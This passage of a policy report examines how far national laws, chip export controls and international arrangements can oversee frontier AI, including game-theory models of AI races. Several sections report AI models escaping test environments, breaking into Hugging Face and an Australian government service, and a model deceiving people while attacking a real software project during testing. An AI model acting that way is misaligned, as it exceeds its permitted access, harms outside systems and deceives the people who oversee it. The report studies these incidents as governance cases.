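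The evidence only weakly supports Reynolds's fear. GovAI found that Britain has never waited longer than the United States for the highest-ranked model, and that the delays it did face came mostly from data protection law. But Britain has never required tests before release, and a company loses less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. Voluntary access is not secure either. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of its Mythos model. GovAI also suggests that US security policy may now threaten European access more than European regulation does.

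The government has meanwhile sought powers over foreign developers through a new clause, proposed in October, for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the clause as too broad and too rushed. If a British energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if it refused. The clause is closer to the emergency power that Caputo and colleagues wanted than to a London effect, because it relies on compulsion and gives other countries no general frontier AI law to imitate.

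### Control of chips and cloud computing

A jurisdiction can't use market access or its own example to influence a developer that doesn't want its customers or its law. Control over chips can still affect that developer if it cannot get enough computing power elsewhere. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated purpose is to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions (BIS (2026)).

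The rule continues to apply to chips when they change owners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The same requirement applies to anyone who resells the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. It also covers an owner who bought chips for other customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company.

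"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas frontier developers train models on tens of thousands. The limit applies to a single data centre or several working as one. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works abroad because a data-centre owner who wants the next generation of American chips has a reason to obey, even if no American court could collect a fine from it.

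The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Some recipients with American headquarters are exempt. The rule removed an earlier category of export control on AI model weights, so in this respect American policy now depends more on controlling hardware.

A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported the first signs of an effect, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Data centres in Asia were already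 looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

These forecasts were made before the 90 days ended, and the rule is not the only cause of delay. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the US government and American companies. American developers can therefore slow foreign rivals without any new law by protecting their own models.

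Chinese companies are also adapting. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times as large. If such gains continue, the same hardware restrictions will hold Chinese developers back less each year.

The American rule affects how quickly Chinese developers can build models, but it does not require them to test a model, publish a safety framework or report an incident. A slower release might reduce risk by leaving more time to prepare, but a company might also skip tests to make up lost time. The United States could in principle grant licences only to customers that accept safety conditions. Chip controls would then be a form of oversight, but they would work only while Chinese companies had no good substitute for American chips.

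### Where the reach of national law ends

A law can claim authority over foreign companies without giving officials any practical way to enforce it. The British committee noted that companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. British officials can still regulate local businesses that use a foreign model, even if its developer has no presence in Britain. For instance, they could stop a British bank from using an unsafe Chinese model, although the developer could keep supplying it to everyone else.

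Foreign regulators have even less power over models that a company uses only internally, because most of their powers over a developer depend on a sale or a local user. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. An incident like this can harm people in another country before the developer offers the model to anyone there. The British committee listed weak controls on internal use, training and containment among the ten gaps it identified. California requires large developers to summarise the risks from internal use, but it can do so fairly easily because several of them have their headquarters there.

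Developers can also move their computing. The EU avoids part of this problem by regulating the models companies sell, wherever they trained them. The United States tries to regulate the chips wherever they go, but its limit leaves some room for evasion. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. Several unconnected data centres, each below the limit, could probably still answer requests from a Chinese company's users, but they would be much less useful for training a large model, because training normally requires the chips to work together.

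### Why disclosure crosses borders more easily than approval or shutdown

When a company publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, officials, journalists and rival developers everywhere can read it, without anyone having to negotiate an agreement or pay for a second version. Most of the facts in it are the same in every country, because a model that can help someone design a virus in San Francisco can also do so in Nairobi. Publishing different accounts for different markets would save little money, and readers could easily compare them.

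Approval rules differ from reporting rules because a company can obey a refusal in one country while selling the model in others. If the EU blocked an unsafe model, Europeans would be somewhat safer, but people elsewhere would be protected only if the developer fixed the model for everyone or other regulators followed the EU's example. Approval rules also give a company a stronger reason to avoid a jurisdiction than reporting rules do, since a refusal can block an entire launch.

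Shutting down a model requires the most authority, because someone has to switch off the computers or compel the people who run them to do it. A European official can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but needs the cooperation of the company or the American authorities to stop the same model running in Texas. The order is easiest to enforce when the company has a lot to lose in Europe.

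The corresponding weakness of disclosure is that foreign readers often cannot make the developer act on what they learn. A Kenyan regulator who reads about a dangerous capability in a Californian document may only be able to advise local users to avoid the model. The EU could use the same document to demand more information or restrict sales. Published information is therefore most useful to governments that have some power over the developer.

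Confidential incident reports also reach other countries less easily than public documents, because the regulator that receives them may be unable or unwilling to share them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post".

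## Does openness between rivals slow an AI race or speed it up?

Rival developers and governments can read published safety documents as easily as regulators can. What they learn may reassure them or make them hurry. Most work on this question uses game theory to calculate what each competitor would do if all pursued their own interests. Such models show how openness could affect a race, but not how real AI developers would behave.

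### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

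A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is low, the teams differ little in skill, so a team can overtake almost any rival by taking fewer precautions.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what it expects the others to do. With two teams, the chance of disaster is:

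- No information (no team knows any capability, even its own): 1 − µ/(2e), or zero once µ reaches 2e.
- Private information (each team knows only its own capability): 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)), or (1 + e)²/(3µ²) once µ reaches 1 + e.
- Public information (every team knows every capability): 1 − µ/(3e), plus (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) once µ exceeds e.

The table applies these formulas, and their general versions for the five-team row.

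| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every row when developers don't know even their own capability. Today's developers have a fair idea of theirs, so comparing private with public information is more useful.

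Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. For an example where it raises the danger, suppose that e is 1, µ is 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If the capabilities become public, the stronger team learns that it leads by only 0.4. It then lowers its safety level to 0.4, the highest level at which a rival with no precautions can't overtake it, and the risk rises to 60%.

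Now suppose the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6. With private information, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% risk. With public information, it sees that it can take every precaution and still win, so the risk falls to zero.

Which effect is larger on average depends on µ and e. With private information, the dangerous winners are weak teams, which win only against even weaker rivals. Any close race is dangerous when information is public, however strong both teams are. As µ grows, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so secrecy becomes safer than openness. When the teams are less hostile, the weaker one has less reason to gamble, and openness can be safer, as in the fourth row. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend more sharing when enmity and the importance of capability are low, and more secrecy when either is high. But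 they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires.

### What luck changes

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it through a parameter called decisiveness, m. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

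1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is the usual mathematical constant, not enmity. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10.

More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, public information is riskier than private information only when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that, two states that learn they are level gain little by cutting safety, while a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up.

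Developers that lose the race can also cause disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the risk rises when the loser's precautions also affect everyone's safety, because each state then bears the burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version of the model fits AI better than the original, in which only the winner's precautions matter, because several developers run powerful systems at the same time.

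The paper illustrates the model with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States responded by building quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Credible Soviet figures might have prevented some of that build-up. Openness sped up the space race in 1957, when the public launch of the satellite Sputnik showed Americans that they were slightly behind and led President Eisenhower to accelerate a delayed satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

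These cases fit the model and illustrate it, but they do not test it. The missile build-up was partly a contest over the number of weapons, whereas the model is about inventing a new one. It is also hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The race is highly decisive if a few months' lead would let one developer automate its research and stay ahead permanently, but much less so if rivals can copy each advance within months.

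### When rivals can react

In both models, competitors choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Each firm can hold back as long as its rival does, and threaten to race if the rival speeds up.

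This threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. Suppose that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and that new models stay secret for six months. A firm that secretly races will gain a lead worth three months of top-speed development before its rival can react. If the risk is low, the firms race even when they can see each other's progress. At intermediate levels of risk, they can both hold back only if the period of secrecy is short enough, and if the risk is high enough, they can do so however long it lasts. Openness doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms may still race at full speed however short the period of secrecy.

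Information about capabilities can therefore start a race or help prevent one. A surprise announcement that two rivals have equal capabilities gives both a reason to hurry, especially if they have no agreement to slow down. Regular information about unreleased models helps each rival check that the other is still restraining its development. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide this information.

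### Inspections can expose secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections able to reveal cheating on an arms control agreement may also reveal secrets of military value. The inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

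Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspections must have at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation to deter it, but that any inspection with more than a 40% chance would expose the host to attack. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides. If a less intrusive method raised the safe limit to 70%, inspections with a 60% to 70% chance of detection would work. If inspection did not expose the host to attack, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could allow more inspection.

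Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors shows how serious the trade-off between transparency and security can be. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections of that office and of the presidential palaces, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off prevented an agreement that could have avoided the 2003 war.

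Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could see them under construction. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Those limits would have required inspections, which Britain feared would show how poorly prepared it was. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar difficulty over medium-range missiles in the early 1980s. They reached a treaty in 1987 after replacing a proposal for inspections anywhere at any time with narrower inspections, some of which used a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

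The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI. Data centres are hard to hide, but an outside observer can't see what their computers are doing. An inspector allowed to see this might also learn how a company trains its models or which military projects it supports. The problem is worse for cyber weapons, which lose most of their value once an opponent knows about them. As Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) put it in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". Technical methods that check one fact without exposing others could ease the problem, as the missile sensor did.

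### Capability, construction and safety

The effect of openness on a race depends largely on whether a developer discloses how capable its system is, how it built the system, or how it keeps the system safe.

Rivals learn where they stand from news about each other's capabilities. Ding (2026) writes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If rumours can redirect a company's research, detailed test results probably can too.

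Disclosing how a system was built helps a weaker rival catch up, which makes the race closer. However, a leader can also trade this knowledge for concessions. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the weaker rival agrees not to pursue a particular technology. When the prize for winning is high, whether such a pact can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

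Information about safety methods is the least likely to speed up a race, because it lets a rival reduce its risk without making its systems more capable. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that competitors may respond to safer technology by taking more risks, which could offset some of the benefit.

Published safety frameworks contain mostly this last kind of information, so a rival learns little from them about the developer's progress. The main exception is model weight security, where too much detail could help someone steal the weights.

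Evaluation results reveal much more about capability. Companies already advertise their models' test scores at release, so a required summary of a released model's results adds little that a rival could use. Results for an unreleased model are more sensitive, because they could show a competitor that it is behind. These same results would also help rivals check compliance with an agreement to slow down.

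Incident reports can contain all three kinds of information. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the news revealed both a failure of containment and what the models could do. Ding studied a similar problem, in which a laboratory must decide whether to publish proof that its model is dangerous. A warning lets others protect themselves, but advanced laboratories are more likely to have such findings, so a rival may infer from the warning that it is behind and needs to catch up.

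In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Advanced laboratories have more to lose when the rival speeds up, so only 18% of them publish evidence of a hazard when they have it, compared with 28% of less advanced laboratories. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. If the government offers a much larger reward for publishing, laboratories issue more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after every one, and the risk is higher than if nobody could issue warnings.

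When a confidential channel is added to the original example, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls to 8%, and the overall safety benefit becomes more than six times as large. This result rests on the assumptions that confidential reports do not leak and that they still reach most of the people who can reduce the danger. It supports the approach of the American state laws, under which companies report incidents to officials rather than to the public. Regulators could keep foreign governments informed by telling them what failed and how to fix it, while withholding details of the model's other abilities.

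### Does oversight at home hand the lead to a rival?

Opponents of regulation argue that a country which restrains its developers will lose to one that does not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. By September 2026, he was advocating slower AI development to give safety research time to catch up.

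*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the argument mathematically, with each country's security equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If precautions slow development, a country that adopts them alone becomes less secure, so both countries race. But this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the formula for security leaves out the danger of an accident.

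Adding a law to the race in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a fairer test. Suppose that two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8 are in different countries, know each other's capability and have an enmity of 1. Without a law, the risk is 60%. If only the stronger team's country requires a safety level of at least 0.5, that team's score (capability minus safety) can't exceed 0.7. The weaker team can then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, and the risk rises to about 90%. If both countries impose the same minimum, the stronger team can raise its safety to almost 0.9 and still win, and the risk falls to about 10%.

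Opponents of regulation are right that when rivals are close, a law that covers only one of them can make that one lose the race. But the law can still reduce the danger. If the leader's country required complete safety, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.6, and the risk would be about 40%, lower than with no law. If the capabilities were instead 1.8 and 0.6, the leader could obey the same law and still win.

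Abiri replies that dropping rules adds little security, and disputes the assumptions that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down much, and that winning without safeguards makes a country safer. On the first, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead gained by deregulation would soon disappear. However, even a short lead could matter in a highly decisive race, and American chip controls may make future leads last longer.

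The evidence that rules don't slow companies much comes largely from environmental regulation. One review cited by Abiri found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. AI may be different, but complying with laws that require a framework and incident reports costs little compared with training a frontier model. Long waits for approval, or a pause, could slow a company much more.

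The third assumption depends on what a country would lose by coming second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If racing carries a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0, even a country sure to win otherwise can expect only 0.85, so it should prefer a safe loss whenever W is below 0.15. If losing would mean domination by an enemy, W could be close to 1, and even a dangerous race might look worthwhile.

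The argument against oversight also depends on the rival not restraining itself. China does regulate AI. However, it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules, and some scholars think competition with the United States influenced the change. If each government relaxes its rules because it expects the other to, both can end up with more risk and no lasting lead.

The argument against oversight holds only if a rule slows developers enough to lose them a lead that matters, the rival does not adopt similar rules, and losing is worse than the added risk of disaster. Abiri's reply holds only if leads are short-lived or of little use, and rules prevent more harm than they cause through delay. The frontier laws now in force in the EU and California mainly require disclosure, so they probably slow developers too little to decide a race. A strict approval requirement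 in one country would be a harder case, especially if its developers were only slightly ahead.

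## How far do governments cooperate on AI oversight now?

As of early December 2026, the United States and China discuss AI risks and have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but no agreement between them places a duty on AI developers. Another group of governments, most of them American allies, goes further and tests models together. Cooperation is deepest inside the European Union, whose 27 members share one law on general-purpose models and one regulator that can enforce it.

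The table places the main arrangements on the scale from talks to joint enforcement.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they exchange | Binding? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Views on risks and benefits | No | Talks |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Warnings about AI incidents | No published duty to warn | Incident notices, agreed in principle |
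| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Test methods and results of joint exercises | No | Shared testing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assessments of existing research | No | Shared evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Views and national experience | No | Talks |
| AI summits | Dozens of governments, plus companies | Declarations and voluntary pledges | No | Talks |
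| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | Technology, training and standards, under the proposal | No | Proposal |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Reports on how they apply it | Yes | Common principles |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU members | Information, rules and enforcement | Yes | Joint enforcement |

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to new talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Their trade negotiators also discussed AI in September, in exchanges that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive". The negotiators proposed a system for reporting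 AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published a list of results, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each list.

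| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are small. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. But the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could later argue that the model involved was not advanced enough to count.

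Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger a warning or what should happen after one.

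It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments may count that meeting as the exchange. But by early December there was no public record of a separate session of the dialogue or of a working incident channel.

The two governments also described the Shenzhen meeting differently. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but in the same sentence he limited this to "major military actions", a much narrower promise. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It records Xi's view that the countries should coordinate against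 AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase appears in neither Bessent's remarks to the press nor the Chinese account, so the article is weak evidence of any further commitment.

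A working channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an American attack. Washington could call to explain the accident, but a government that had attacked on purpose would give the same explanation. The call would be more convincing if it came before China discovered the break-in and included records that Chinese specialists could check. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond.

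Regular talks might help to develop those criteria. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. However, the two governments may want different things from such talks. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials expect Americans to use the talks this way, they have a reason to reveal less.

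### Joint tests by AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By the third exercise, in 2025, institutes were testing AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. The main purpose was to compare methods. Two laboratories testing the same model can get different scores because of apparently minor choices, such as the settings under which it runs.

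This work has to come before mutual recognition, because a French regulator can't sensibly accept a Japanese test result without knowing whether French specialists would have obtained a similar one. But the network does not require members to accept each other's results, test models before release or act if a model fails. Members also depend largely on developers for access to unreleased models.

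Governments can test some foreign models without any cooperation. In September 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation that judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American models. The institute could run these tests without China's permission because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. But a government that tests only its rival's models has an interest in finding faults, so the rival is unlikely to trust the results.

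### The United Nations, the summits and China's proposal

The UN has the widest membership but the least power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence for governments but may not prescribe policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its summaries could help countries with few specialists. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

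The summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China signed the Paris declaration in 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

Those declarations are not binding, but the summits have had some practical effect. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), promised to publish safety frameworks. California and the EU have since turned similar promises into legal duties for some developers. The companies might have published frameworks anyway, so the extent of the summit's influence is uncertain. The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments a common account of the evidence even when they disagree about policy.

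China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasised sharing the benefits of AI, helping poorer countries develop it and coordinating standards. It did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers. The organisation might therefore do more to spread AI than to supervise it, even if many countries joined.

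The Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty that is also open to countries outside Europe. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security. The parties must report on how they apply it, but it gives no international body the power to stop a dangerous model.

### What keeps the United States and China apart?

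Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave participants in a July 2026 meeting a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The September agreement narrowed the US-China divide on incidents, but the two countries remained far apart on common rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

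Disputes over technology make agreement harder. The American rule on the use of advanced chips by foreign data centres took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

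Lim and Kok also describe accusations of AI theft. A company that believes its rivals copy its models will be reluctant to let officials share detailed test results with those rivals' government. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details.

Each side has also suspected that warnings about AI are a trick to help the other. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China compete. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both accusations came before the September summit, and the tone has since softened.

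In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

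The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss such risks openly within the party, but much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers. Chinese leaders could believe the whole essay and still fear that the United States would break an agreement. They could also use the warning to argue for a larger Chinese role in global institutions.

### Who had to be told about the July 2026 incident?

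In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model took harmful action against a real software project outside the test. It also deceived people to get its way. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The case involved a British public body, an American company and a project that people in any country might use. The British government knew about it because its own institute had run the test. If Anthropic had run the same test privately, no British law would have required it to tell the government.

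California law probably didn't require Anthropic to report the incident either. The incident did no harm, and the state's exception for deceptive models covers only deception of the developer, whereas this model deceived outsiders. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and there was no federal reporting law.

The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines them by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A failed attack that caused no harm would probably not qualify. The Commission could still learn about it by asking, as it did when it questioned Anthropic about safety incidents in November, but that was four months later.

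No international arrangement required anyone to warn other governments. The institute network has no duty to send alerts. The United States and China had not yet agreed to create their channel, and its threshold is still unknown. The government of the country where the project's maintainer lived had no right to a warning. Foreign officials who had not heard privately could learn about it from the news after the story became public in August.

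The laws mostly require reports of harm, and this was a near miss, so the process failed at its first step. A similar attack that succeeded would expose a second weakness. Suppose harmful code spread from the project to hospitals in Germany, China and Kenya, and patients died. Anthropic would have to tell California's emergency office if the state's definition covered the deaths. It would also have to report directly to the EU if the model was on the European market.

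A warning would reach China only if California's officials passed a report to the federal government, which they may do but do not have to, and federal officials then decided to use the new channel. Kenya belongs to the institute network, but neither California nor the network would have to tell it anything. German officials would have the best chance of a prompt warning, because of European law rather than cooperation with the United States.

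EconoTimes reports a similar incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. This incident and the Hugging Face break-in are among at least three known cases in 2026 in which American companies' models acted against outside systems during tests or training. Regulators would have far more to learn from under a rule that covered near misses than under one that applied only after deaths.

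### Why cooperation varies by issue

Outside the EU, governments have cooperated most on shared testing, because comparing test methods gives away few secrets and helps every institute do its own job. The main weakness is that China, whose developers are the closest rivals to American ones, does not take part.

Incident warnings are harder for a government to give, because it has to admit a failure and may reveal what its companies' models can do. But both sides benefit if a warning stops one from mistaking an accident for an attack. This shared benefit probably explains why two rivals could agree on a channel while still in dispute over chips. Cooperation on incidents is therefore a fairly high political priority, but there will be little of it in practice until the channel has staff, a threshold for issuing warnings and a record of use.

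The United States and China have agreed on principles for military AI but have no way to check that they are followed. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and according to Bessent's account of Shenzhen, a similar principle would cover other major operations. The September talks also produced a promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw such working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable.

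EU governments cooperate closely on rules for developers, but cooperation elsewhere is weak. American, European and Chinese companies may face similar duties, but their regulators do not enforce each other's decisions. The United States and China have no agreement to limit AI development, such as a cap on the size of training runs. A cap would require each government to give up possible advantages and trust that its rival was doing the same.

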